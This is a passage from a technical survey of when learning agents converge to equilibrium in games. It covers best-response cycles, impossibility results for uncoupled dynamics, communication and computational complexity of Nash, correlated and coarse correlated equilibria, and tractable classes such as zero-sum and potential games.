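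Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for a feature of the payoff table that predicts when learning will fail to converge. They let two players take turns switching to a best response, which leads either to a pure equilibrium or to a cycle like the one in Matching Pennies. They then simulated six learning rules, including fictitious play and the replicator equation, on 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player, using 100 starting points for each game. The share of best-response cycles in a game explained more than three quarters of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge.

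Such cycles become more common as the number of actions grows. When the players' payoffs are unrelated, 12.5 per cent of games with two actions per player contain at least one cycle, compared with 84 per cent of games with 30 actions per player. Competition also makes cycles more common. With ten actions per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, 97.3 per cent of games contain at least one.

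*Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for the chance that two players who take turns reach a pure equilibrium from a random start. For unrelated payoffs, the formula gives the following figures.

| Actions per player | Chance of reaching a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 77% |
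| 10 | 48% |
| 30 | 30% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 6% |

With more than two players, the outcome depends on the order in which they move. If ten players, each with ten actions, move in a fixed rotation, they reach a pure equilibrium less than 1 per cent of the time. In simulations by Heinrich and colleagues where a random player moved each time, play almost always reached a pure equilibrium if the game had one, and about 63 per cent of large random games have one. A fixed rotation can trap the players in a cycle that a random order would eventually break. To predict convergence, an analyst who knows every payoff may therefore still need to know who updates when.

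These figures are for random payoff tables, and real games may be atypical. Pangallo and colleagues compare their work with the ecologist Robert May's finding that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, even though many real ones persist. Some important classes of games have no best-response cycles, such as potential games, in which a single quantity rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. The simulations may also count slow convergence as failure, since Pangallo and colleagues ran fictitious play for only 5,000 rounds. The results are good evidence that convergence depends on particular conditions, such as aligned interests or fast forgetting, but weaker evidence about how often those conditions are absent in markets or groups of software agents.

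### Games that can imitate almost anything

Andrade and colleagues proved that replicator learning in a two-player game can imitate essentially any smooth system that evolves over time, not only those that cycle or turn chaotic. For any such system, margin of error and length of time, there is a payoff table on which learning tracks the system within that margin for that long, after a suitable change of coordinates. Both players have the same payoff table and start from the same strategy, so a single set of probabilities describes both.

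The proof first approximates the system's equations by polynomials and rewrites them as growth rates of imaginary species. These rates may depend on products of populations, such as x times z, while payoffs in the game depend only on single probabilities. The proof therefore treats each product as a new species. The growth rate of xz is the growth rate of x plus that of z, so once enough species have been added, every rate depends only on single populations. A standard conversion then turns the species into actions and the rates into payoffs.

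Andrade and colleagues used this method to build a game with 11 actions from the Lorenz equations, a simple model of air currents and the best-known example of chaos. These equations are already polynomial, so the game reproduces their behaviour exactly and indefinitely.

Average regret still approaches zero in this game. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of an action's probability grows at a rate equal to the action's payoff minus the player's average payoff. Over time, these differences add up to the player's total regret for not having always played that action. A probability can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't rise above zero. If a player starts with 11 equally likely actions, its total regret is therefore at most ln 11, or about 2.4, however long it plays. After 1,000 units of time, regret is at most 0.0024 per unit, even if the strategies are chaotic throughout.

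Knowing that a player has low regret is therefore almost no help in predicting what it will do next. Someone has to design a game's payoffs to make it behave like the Lorenz equations, so the theorem does not show that ordinary games behave this way. It does rule out a simple general theory of where learning leads, because such a theory would have to cover every kind of behaviour that smooth systems can produce.

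### When the current strategy converges

Predicting what agents will do tomorrow requires their current strategies to converge, not just their averages over time. Andrade and colleagues cite a proof that, in almost all games, a broad family of learning rules, including the replicator equation, can settle stably only on pure equilibria. In a game like Matching Pennies, whose only equilibrium is mixed, players who use these rules will not settle on an equilibrium.

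In zero-sum games, small changes to the learning rules can make players' current strategies converge. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists several such changes, but also proves that for some games no rule of a very general kind always leads to equilibrium. One of these changes is optimism, in which a player treats the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next round's. When it updates its weights, it counts the latest round's payoffs twice and subtracts those of the round before.

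Suppose the players of Matching Pennies multiply weights by powers of 1.5 instead of 2. Near the equilibrium, their distance from it grows by about 8 per cent per round under the ordinary rule and shrinks by about 11 per cent under the optimistic rule. The step size matters, because with powers of 2 the players spiral outwards even under the optimistic rule.

In 2025 Yang Cai, Haipeng Luo, Chen-Yu Wei and Weiqiang Zheng found a way to turn convergence of the averages into convergence of actual play. Each player runs a learning rule privately and plays the average of the strategies the rule has recommended so far. In a two-player game, payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so a player can work out what each action would have earned against the opponent's latest recommendation and pass those payoffs to its rule. In zero-sum games with n actions, an optimistic rule used this way brings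 the players within a constant times (ln n)/T of equilibrium after T rounds. If players see only the payoffs of the actions they take, the error shrinks roughly as one over the fifth root of T, so halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds.

The method works only if all the players adopt it and the averages converge. It would not help players using fictitious play in Shapley's game, because their averages never converge. It also makes players slow to adapt. After 10,000 rounds, a new recommendation gets only 1/10,000 of the weight in a player's strategy, so the player will keep following its old strategy long after the payoffs change.

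## Limits that apply to every learning rule

Several theorems limit convergence for whole families of learning rules, so replacing a rule that cycles with a cleverer one may not help. Some of these theorems concern players who know only their own payoffs, and others apply even when every player knows the whole game.

### Players who know only their own payoffs

Under fictitious play, multiplicative weights or the replicator equation, players respond to their own payoffs and to others' behaviour, but not to others' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such rules uncoupled. The restriction is realistic, because people's actions are much easier to observe than their motives. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no rule in a broad class of uncoupled rules leads to equilibrium in every game, even if every game considered has only one equilibrium.

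Their proof uses a three-player game by James Jordan. Each player chooses A or B. Player 1 earns 1 for choosing differently from player 2. Player 2 earns 1 for choosing differently from player 3, and player 3 earns 1 for choosing differently from player 1. At the only equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 1/2.

Suppose some uncoupled rule always converges to equilibrium. If player 3's reward for playing A against player 1's B rises from 1 to 1.041, the new equilibrium has player 1 play A with probability 0.51, while the other two still mix half and half. Player 1 must then stay at 0.51 when the others are at 1/2, because otherwise the rule would move play away from the equilibrium. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games and it does not know player 3's, so it also stays at 0.51 in the original game, although its equilibrium probability there is 1/2. The same argument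 applies to every player and every probability close to 1/2.

So when one player alone is slightly away from its equilibrium strategy, it does nothing to correct itself. The players' reactions to one another cannot make up for this. Near an equilibrium, a matrix of partial derivatives describes how each player's strategy responds to small displacements, and convergence requires all the matrix's eigenvalues to have negative real parts. The eigenvalues sum to the total of the diagonal entries, which measure how strongly each player corrects itself. Here those entries are all zero, so the real parts cannot all be negative.

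The theorem covers rules that are smooth and deterministic, run in continuous time and depend only on the current strategies. It also requires small displacements to die out exponentially, so it does not exclude a rule that approaches equilibrium more slowly. It does not assume that players are rational or even that they try to improve their payoffs, whereas earlier results of this kind, beginning with Shapley's, did assume something like that. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that the lack of information is enough to prevent convergence.

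The proof works for any family of games that includes every game close to Jordan's, so the failure does not depend on a rare coincidence in the payoffs. The result does not apply to zero-sum games, where a player can work out the opponent's payoffs from its own.

Hart and Mas-Colell also compare their result with Aumann and Brandenburger's observation that players are at an equilibrium if each knows its own payoffs and the others' strategies and plays a best response. An uncoupled rule uses exactly this information, which is enough to keep players at an equilibrium but not to bring them to one.

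### What memory and random search can rescue

*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) points out that the theorem depends on players keeping track of only the current strategies. In a higher-order rule, each player also maintains private running quantities, which it can use to anticipate where the others are heading. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) studies rules of this kind that adjust strategies toward higher payoffs. If a game has an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses every action, some such rule leads to it from nearby starting points, and still does if the payoffs change slightly. But for each of these rules, there is another game with a single equilibrium that the rule does not reach, so someone has to choose a rule that suits the game.

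Random search is more powerful. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, considered games played in rounds, with players who can randomise and who remember recent actions. Remembering two rounds is enough to reach a pure equilibrium whenever the game has one:

- If everyone has just repeated their previous action, and a player's own action is a best response, that player repeats it again.
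- Otherwise, the player picks one of its actions at random.

Once the players hit a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there. Until then, at least one player keeps picking at random, so they eventually hit one twice in a row.

Remembering a single round is not enough, as the following game shows. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
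| B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is for both players to play C. A player who is making a best response must not move, because the other player's payoffs might make the current cell the only pure equilibrium. In every cell except (C, C), exactly one player is making a best response, so only the other can move. If neither is playing C, at most one of them can switch to it. When only one player is playing C, the other is making a best response and does not move, so play never reaches (C, C) from any other cell.

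Mixed equilibria require more memory. Players who remember a fixed number of rounds can make their long-run frequencies approach an approximate equilibrium, but in some games the probabilities they use from round to round do not converge. Suppose they remember ten rounds in a game whose only equilibrium is mixed. Eventually they will, by chance, play the same combination of actions ten times in a row. A player who remembers only those ten rounds cannot tell this game from one in which that combination is the equilibrium, so it must respond wrongly in one of the two.

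Players can avoid this problem by storing the result of a search as well as recent actions. They search at random for a block of play whose action frequencies form an approximate equilibrium, then save those frequencies and use them as their probabilities for choosing actions from then on.

These rules converge by trying all combinations of actions, which takes a very long time in large games. With ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, the two-round rule needs about a million rounds to hit the equilibrium twice in a row by chance. With twenty players it needs about a trillion. Players must also be willing to try bad actions. Hart and Mas-Colell note that in Jordan's game, even forbidding players only their currently worst action prevents convergence, because each player has two actions and would then always have to play a best response.

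### How much the players have to tell each other

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm found a way to limit how fast any uncoupled rule can be, by counting the bits players must communicate. Players who know only their own payoffs have to learn something about the others' payoffs before they can reach an equilibrium, and they can do so only by watching what the others do. In each round, a player with two actions reveals at most one bit. If finding an equilibrium requires a billion bits and each round reveals at most thirty, any uncoupled rule takes at least about 33 million rounds to find it.

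Lower bounds on communication require no unproved assumptions, such as the hardness of PPAD. They count only the messages players exchange and allow each player unlimited computing power, so they would hold even if P = NP. They also hold when players cooperate fully and share information in the best possible way.

*The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007) applied this idea to games with n players and two actions each. Hart and Mansour started from a standard problem in which two people each hold a list of n-bit strings and want to know whether the lists share a string. In the worst case, any deterministic method requires 2ⁿ bits of communication.

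In the corresponding game, each player chooses 0 or 1, so their joint choice is an n-bit string. Half the players earn 2 each if the string is on the first list, and the other half earn 2 each if it is on the second. If the string is not on a group's list, two of the group's members play Matching Pennies, and one of them will want to switch. A pure equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the lists share a string. With 30 players, finding a pure equilibrium or establishing that none exists can take 2³⁰ bits of communication, or at least 36 million rounds.

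Random games can be as hard as specially designed ones. Suppose that in a game with n players, a coin flip decides which of a player's two actions is better, separately for each combination of the others' actions. Hart and Mansour proved that the average communication needed to find a pure equilibrium, or to rule one out, still grows in proportion to 2ⁿ.

The proof for exact mixed equilibria uses a modified version of Jordan's game in which one player's payoffs contain 2ⁿ⁻² yes-or-no facts and another player's equilibrium probability depends on all of them. That player cannot find the exact probability without learning every fact. A rough value would reveal very little about these facts, so this argument does not work for approximate equilibria.

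*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) proves that, for some small fixed ε, n players with two actions each must exchange a number of bits that grows exponentially with n to find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, even if they can randomise their messages. The same is true if a small fraction of the players are allowed to play strategies that are far from best responses. For two players with N actions each, the required number of bits grows at least as fast as some fixed power of N.

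The proof starts from a version of End-of-the-Line in which two players each hold half of the information about the graph. Neither can tell alone where a path goes next, so finding an endpoint takes a lot of communication, however fast they compute. As in the proof of PPAD-hardness, the proof then turns the path into a continuous map whose approximate fixed points lie at the path's ends. In the final game, the first player tries to choose the same point as the second, and the second tries to choose the point to which the map sends the first player's choice. Both succeed only near a fixed point. Since neither player knows the whole map, the game also rewards each of them for revealing the information the other needs.

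Approximate equilibria are hard to find but take very little communication to check. By the sampling argument, every two-player game has one that can be described in about (log N)² bits, and each player can check its own part and report the result in a single bit.

*Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Göös and Rubinstein, 2018) raised the two-player bound to almost N². A payoff table has N² entries, so in the worst case the players can do little better than send one of the tables in full. The paper also compares this with two easier goals, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action and tells each player its part, and no player gains by disobeying. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing from the mediator. The table shows how the resources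 needed to find approximate versions grow with N. The last column counts the payoffs that an analyst with unlimited computing power must look up.

| Goal | Bits the players exchange | Payoffs the analyst looks up |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Nearly N² | Nearly N² |
| Correlated equilibrium | At most about N log N | At least about N |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | A power of log N | About N, up to logarithmic factors |

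The gap is much larger with many players. If n players have two actions each, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium takes exponentially many look-ups, while finding an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium takes roughly n. Hart and Mansour likewise showed that players can find an exact correlated equilibrium with communication that is polynomial in n. The payoff tables are equally large in both cases, so their size alone does not explain why Nash equilibria are so hard to find. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that coordination must be present in either the equilibrium concept or the rule that leads to it. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator can coordinate the players, but in a Nash equilibrium they randomise independently.

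These bounds apply only when ε is small. For two players and an ε of 0.382, a number of bits polynomial in log N is enough. The two-player bound is also modest in practice, because two software agents with 100 actions each could exchange their payoff tables of 10,000 numbers.

The exponential bound for many players is more serious, but it depends on payoffs that take exponentially many numbers to describe. If each player's payoff depends on only a few other players, everyone can announce their payoffs in short messages. An agent with unlimited computing power could then compute an equilibrium, but ordinary agents would face a PPAD-hard problem.

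### Players who know the whole game

Milionis and colleagues proved that no continuous, deterministic learning rule that depends only on the current strategies converges, in a strong sense, to equilibrium in every game. This holds even if every player knows all the payoffs and can compute anything. Their proof uses a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
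|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Action 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Action 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

For each player, action 1 is always at least as good as the other two. Action 2 is equally good only if the opponent never plays 1, and action 3 is equally good only if the opponent never plays 3. These ties produce infinitely many equilibria, which form a closed loop with six corners. With the row player's action written first, the corners are, in order, (1, 1), (3, 1), (3, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 3). Along each side, one player gradually shifts probability from one action to another while the other player keeps playing the same action.

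A simple rule seems to work. The players choose one equilibrium, say (1, 1), and move straight towards it at a speed proportional to the total amount they could gain by changing strategy. That amount is zero at every equilibrium, so they stop if they reach another one on the way. From any starting point, they end at an equilibrium.

But this is not robust to small errors. If the players start very close to (2, 2), the rule takes them across the middle of the loop to (1, 1). The rule does not move them at any point of the loop, so tiny errors could then carry them around the loop back to (2, 2). One more tiny error would push them off the loop again, and they would repeat the cycle. The players can therefore keep returning to the points they cross in the middle of the loop, even though those points are not equilibria.

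A point is called chain recurrent if a player who starts there and follows the rule could return to it with the help of arbitrarily small errors. Every equilibrium where the rule stops is chain recurrent, and so is every point on a cycle.

In the 1970s, Charles Conley proved that every continuous rule on a region like this one eventually brings play to the rule's chain recurrent points. More exactly, for each rule there is a quantity that falls steadily along every path until play reaches those points. Milionis and colleagues therefore count a rule as converging to equilibrium only if its chain recurrent points are exactly the equilibria.

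No rule meets this requirement in the Kohlberg–Mertens game. The set of all strategy combinations is a solid four-dimensional region without holes. A rule that met the requirement would gradually press this whole region into a thin ring around the loop of equilibria. A continuous rule cannot do this because the ring has a hole, just as a drumskin cannot be pulled onto its rim without tearing. Milionis and colleagues made this argument precise with the Conley index, which records the holes in an attracting set. If the index of the equilibria differs from that of the whole region, play from some starting points must stay away from the equilibria.

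The game is degenerate, since its loop of equilibria depends on exact ties that almost any small change to the payoffs would break. Milionis and colleagues showed that in every nondegenerate two-player game, moving straight towards a chosen equilibrium does meet their requirement. Such games have finitely many separate equilibria, so small errors cannot carry players from one to the next.

They also proved a version for approximate equilibria that does not depend on exact ties. The ε-Nash equilibria of the Kohlberg–Mertens game form a thickened loop, and numerical calculations show that its hole stays open up to an ε of at least 0.09. Small changes to the payoffs do not close the hole, so a game chosen at random has a nonzero chance of having this property.

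But this version also requires the chain recurrent points to be exactly the ε-Nash equilibria. In a slightly altered game without ties, players can still move straight to an exact equilibrium, which is also an ε-Nash equilibrium. This behavior fails the requirement only because the players do not also stay put at all the other ε-Nash equilibria. An analyst who only wants to know whether play will end close to equilibrium has no reason to require that.

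### Rules that converge but are hard to compute

In most games, then, topology does not stop players who know all the payoffs from converging to an equilibrium. But "move straight towards a chosen equilibrium" is hardly a learning rule, because the players need to know the equilibrium before they start. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras asked in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (February 2026) whether any rule that always converges is also locally tractable, meaning that players can compute each step in polynomial time, even if the rule takes exponentially many steps.

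The first result is that the straight-line rule is not locally tractable unless P = PPAD. Computing the rule's direction at a single point would identify a line that contains an equilibrium. Where this line passes through the region of strategy combinations, the set of actions in use can change only at the two ends, so there are at most three sets to check. In a two-player game, each check only requires solving linear equations, so computing one step of the rule would be enough to find the equilibrium.

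Biggar and colleagues also built a more elaborate family of rules that uses all the equilibria of a nondegenerate game, which are always odd in number. The construction orders the equilibria along some direction and cuts the region into slabs with a flat slice through every second one. On a slice, players move straight towards its equilibrium. Inside a slab, they move roughly towards the equilibrium there, but their direction gradually blends into that of the nearest slice to avoid jumps.

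If players could compute such a rule quickly, an analyst could use it to decide quickly whether a game has more than one equilibrium. The analyst would pick a random point and check whether the rule's direction leads exactly to an equilibrium. It always does if the game has only one, but if there are several, the blending makes the direction miss them all at almost every point. Because this decision problem is NP-hard, every problem in NP would then have a fast randomised algorithm, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

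These results concern two particular constructions. A more general theorem covers every learning rule with a tractable measure of progress, meaning a number that improves with each step until the players reach an equilibrium. If players could quickly compute both the next step and this measure, finding an equilibrium would become a local search problem, in which one keeps making improvements until none is left. All of PPAD would then lie in PLS, the class of such problems, and PPAD would equal CLS, the overlap of the two classes. Researchers generally doubt that PPAD equals CLS.

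This rules out the most familiar way of proving that a learning rule converges, which is to find an easily computed quantity that keeps improving. By Conley's theorem, a quantity that keeps improving exists whenever convergence is robust, but it may be hard to compute.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the result holds without a measure of progress. Their Impossibility Conjecture states that if a locally tractable rule converges to equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. The usual hardness results do not imply this, because they only show that equilibria take a long time to find, and the conjecture places no limit on how long the rule takes. The Lemke–Howson algorithm reaches equilibria by very long sequences of easy steps, although it follows particular paths and does not specify how players should move from an arbitrary starting point.

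There is also reason to expect a proof to be difficult. All the arguments above, except the one about progress measures, treat the rule as a black box and use where it leads from certain points to solve a hard problem. To study this method, Biggar and colleagues describe a game between a prover, Bob, and an adversary, Alice. Alice claims to have a rule that always converges. Bob may ask for its next step at polynomially many points, and he wins if he can then find an approximate equilibrium or if no convergent rule fits Alice's answers.

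If P ≠ PPAD, Alice wins. At every point Bob asks about, she answers with a tiny step in the direction given by a standard rule closely related to Nash's map. Bob could have computed these steps himself, so he learns nothing from them. But some convergent rule agrees with all her answers. It takes players straight to an equilibrium from almost everywhere and follows her answers only inside tiny balls around the points Bob chose. Players who start in one of these balls soon leave it, and Biggar and colleagues show that they cannot get trapped in a cycle between balls. A proof of the conjecture would therefore probably have to examine how a program computes the rule, not just the steps it produces.

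The conjecture still appears to be open. Biggar and colleagues find it very plausible, mainly because economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have looked for an efficient rule for decades without success. A counterexample would not necessarily make equilibrium a good prediction, since players might still need exponentially many steps to reach it. The counterexample would also have to use information that uncoupled players lack, or fall outside the conditions of Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem.

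Biggar and colleagues propose describing a game by where learning leads. They would model behaviour with the replicator equation and ask how likely play is to end up in each of its attractors, given a distribution of starting points. An attractor can be an equilibrium, a cycle or something more complicated. They conjecture that a polynomial-time algorithm can describe all the attractors of any game. This may be optimistic, because replicator learning can imitate chaotic systems. The predictions would also apply only to players whose learning resembles the replicator equation.

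## Equilibria and games for which computation is easy

Probably no fast algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of every game, but an analyst can restrict the games or keep all of them and accept a looser kind of equilibrium. The restricted classes include games in which two players have exactly opposed interests, and games in which any change of strategy that benefits the player making it also raises one shared quantity. The looser kind of equilibrium allows the players' choices to be correlated.

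### Two players with opposed interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player maximises its own payoff by minimising the other's. Each can therefore find an equilibrium strategy alone, by maximising the average payoff it can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

Suppose Even wins 3 from Odd when both coins show heads, wins 1 when both show tails, and loses 2 when they differ. If Even plays heads with probability x, it looks for the largest payoff v that it can guarantee:

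maximise v, subject to 3x − 2(1 − x) ≥ v, (1 − x) − 2x ≥ v and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The first two inequalities cover Odd playing heads and Odd playing tails. As x rises, Even's payoff against heads rises and its payoff against tails falls, so v is largest where the two payoffs are equal, at x = 3/8 and v = −1/8. Odd solves the mirror-image problem and can hold Even to −1/8, also by playing heads with probability 3/8. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that the two values of v agree in every such game. Because they agree, neither player can do better by changing strategy, so the two solutions form a Nash equilibrium.

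If Even has n actions, the program has n probabilities and one inequality for each of Odd's actions j,

x₁A₁ⱼ + x₂A₂ⱼ + … + xₙAₙⱼ ≥ v,

where Aᵢⱼ is Even's payoff when it plays i and Odd plays j. Any solution for Even forms an equilibrium with any solution for Odd, so the players do not have to agree on which equilibrium to play.

Algorithms that solve linear programs in polynomial time have existed for decades. In November 2026 OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the payoffs have. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

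The method does not extend to three players. Any two-player game can be made into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has only one action and receives whatever makes the payoffs add up to zero. The new game has the same equilibria as the old one, so finding them is PPAD-hard.

### Potential games

In a potential game, whenever one player alone changes its action, a single number called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The standard example is choosing routes through traffic. Suppose three drivers can each use road A, which takes as many minutes as it has users, or road B, which takes twice as many minutes as it has users. For each road, add up the times that its first, second and later users would face as they join one by one. The potential is minus the total for both roads, because drivers want less travel time. If all three drivers use A,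 each takes 3 minutes and the total is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If one moves to B, that driver's time falls from 3 minutes to 2, and the total also falls by one, to (1 + 2) + 2 = 5. No driver can then gain by switching roads, so this is a pure equilibrium.

If players move one at a time, every improving move raises the potential, so they can never return to an earlier combination of actions. There are finitely many combinations, so the moves must stop, and they can stop only at a pure equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, by contrast, the players can cycle forever.

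But the moves may take a very long time to stop. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1, and all of them earn the position of their joint choice in this list, counting from 0:

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.

Each entry differs from the next in one player's choice, so an unlucky order of improving moves takes the players through the whole list. With 30 players, such a list has over a billion entries. The players could skip most of it if the right player moved first, but *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) shows that exponentially long sequences also occur when players take turns in a fixed order.

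Following improving moves is a form of local search. PLS, or "polynomial local search", is the class of problems in which every candidate has a score and a fast procedure either finds a better neighbouring candidate or establishes that there is none. If the payoff table of a potential game is written out in full, a computer can scan it for a pure equilibrium. For games with many players and a short description, such as traffic networks, Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) proves that it is also PLS-complete to achieve a much weaker goal, finding a combination of actions in which no player is using its worst one.

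Finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, of a congestion game, in which players compete for shared resources, is a problem in both PPAD and PLS. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) that the problems in both classes are exactly those in CLS ("continuous local search"), a class that Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had defined for problems like finding a point where gradient descent stops. Babichenko and Rubinstein showed in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (2020) that finding a mixed equilibrium of these games is among the hardest problems in CLS. Cryptographic assumptions imply that CLS contains hard problems, so this result is good evidence that no fast exact method exists.

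Babichenko and Rubinstein's proof uses interactions among five players at a time. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) extends the result to traffic networks where each road's travel time is proportional to its number of users, and to networks of pairs who share a common payoff. The known hard problem involves squares, but the potential of such a network contains products of two players' probabilities and never the square of one. The 2026 proof therefore replaces each square with the product of two copies and adds players who act as switches. If a switch randomises, its copies agree and give the answer. If none does, the switches' actions solve a discrete local search problem that encodes the same answer.

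These results concern exact equilibria. With n players and payoffs between 0 and 1, the potential can vary by at most n, because one player's change of action shifts it by at most 1 and at most n such changes turn any combination of actions into any other. If players move only when they gain more than ε, each move raises the potential by more than ε, so they must stop within n/ε moves. A hundred drivers therefore reach a 0.01-Nash equilibrium in at most 10,000 moves, though 0.01 may be a large share of an ordinary journey time if the payoff scale includes the worst possible jam.

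### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Traffic lights coordinate drivers by telling some to go and others to stop, and each driver does best to obey if the others do. Robert Aumann generalised this idea in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions a with probability μ(a) and tells each player only its own part. Let uᵢ(a) be player i's payoff if everyone obeys, and uᵢ(s′, a₋ᵢ) its payoff if it plays s′ while the others obey. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying, which means that, for every player i and every pair of actions s and s′,

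Σ μ(a) [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(s′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0, summed over the combinations in which i's action is s.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player can only commit to s′ in advance, so for every player i and strategy s′, the same inequality has to hold only when summed over all combinations.

The unknowns μ(a) are never multiplied together, so these conditions form a linear program. For two players with 100 actions each, the program has 10,000 unknowns, with 19,800 inequalities for a correlated equilibrium and 200 for a coarse correlated equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently, which makes μ(a) a product of separate probabilities. Without that requirement, the average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, and a duality argument proves existence without Brouwer's theorem.

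The linear program for correlated equilibria has a number of unknowns that grows exponentially with the number of players. But Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden found a polynomial-time method for finding a correlated equilibrium when each player has a manageable number of actions and a computer can quickly calculate average payoffs.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) compares the three kinds of equilibrium in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and each player loses 6 in a tie.

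| Equilibrium | Play | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Each player independently picks one of the three actions at random | −2 |
| Correlated | The mediator picks one of the six combinations without a tie at random | 0 |
| Coarse correlated | The mediator picks scissors against paper or paper against scissors, with equal probability | 0 |

The last row is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper would switch to rock, knowing that the opponent will play scissors. But committing to rock in advance earns only 0 on average, and committing to paper or scissors risks ties. If the players start at rock against scissors and take turns best-responding, they cycle through the six combinations forever, and their average play is the correlated equilibrium in the table.

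### From regret to equilibrium

Players can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium on average without a mediator. Suppose they play a¹, a², …, aᵀ over T rounds, and let μ be the distribution of the action profile in a round picked uniformly at random. Player i's average payoff is Σ μ(a) uᵢ(a). If it had played s′ in every round and the others' actions had stayed the same, its average payoff would have been Σ μ(a) uᵢ(s′, a₋ᵢ). Its regret per round is the largest difference, over all s′, between the second sum and the first. So if every player's regret per round is at most ε, no player could gain more than ε on average by committing to a fixed action, and μ is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε.

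This argument works for any number of players. If they all use multiplicative weights, the guarantee after a given number of rounds is the same for a thousand players as for two. Reaching a correlated equilibrium requires low swap regret, which compares a player's earnings with what it would have earned under a fixed substitution rule, such as playing rock every time it had played paper. Some learning rules also achieve vanishing swap regret.

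*A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that low regret also leads to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Suppose Even earns w on average in a coarse correlated equilibrium with error ε. Even's best fixed action against Odd's overall frequencies earns at most w + ε, and Odd's best fixed action against Even's overall frequencies leaves Even with at least w − ε. If both players draw independently from their own overall frequencies, Even's payoff lies between these two bounds, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy.

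Outside zero-sum games, a coarse correlated equilibrium may permit behaviour that no sensible player would choose. Suppose two players each pick left or right and earn 1 if they match. Each can choose carefully or sloppily, and being sloppy reduces its payoff by 0.1 whatever the other player does. If both alternate in step between sloppy left and sloppy right, each earns 0.9 per round. A player who switched to any fixed action would match only half the time and earn at most 0.5. Neither player therefore has any regret, and the play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both would always do better by making the same choices carefully. A correlated equilibrium rules this out, since a player told "sloppy left" gains 0.1 by switching to careful left.

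Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, constructed no-regret learning rules that converge to equilibria of this kind. But the most common rules, such as multiplicative weights, rarely play an action that has done clearly worse than another so far. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) proves that if two players use rules with this property and their average play converges, neither ends up using an action that is dominated given what the opponent plays. Piliouras and colleagues also proved that swap regret can fall at the best possible rate while the players' strategies are chaotic.

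### When players have too many strategies to list

The linear program and the usual swap-regret rules track each player's actions one by one. This is impossible when an action is a complete plan or a division of a budget among many uses. A player with 30 yes-or-no decisions has over a billion plans. Researchers had long hoped that correlated equilibria would remain easier to compute than Nash equilibria in such games, but several results from 2026 show that they often do not.

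*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Ioannis Anagnostides and five co-authors, October) concerns polytope games, in which each player chooses a point in a region defined by linear inequalities and receives a payoff that is linear in its own choice. Finding a correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete if the answer must list its combinations of strategies and the error must be exponentially small. Given the PCP-for-PPAD theorem, the problem is also hard when the error shrinks only as fast as some inverse power of the game's size.

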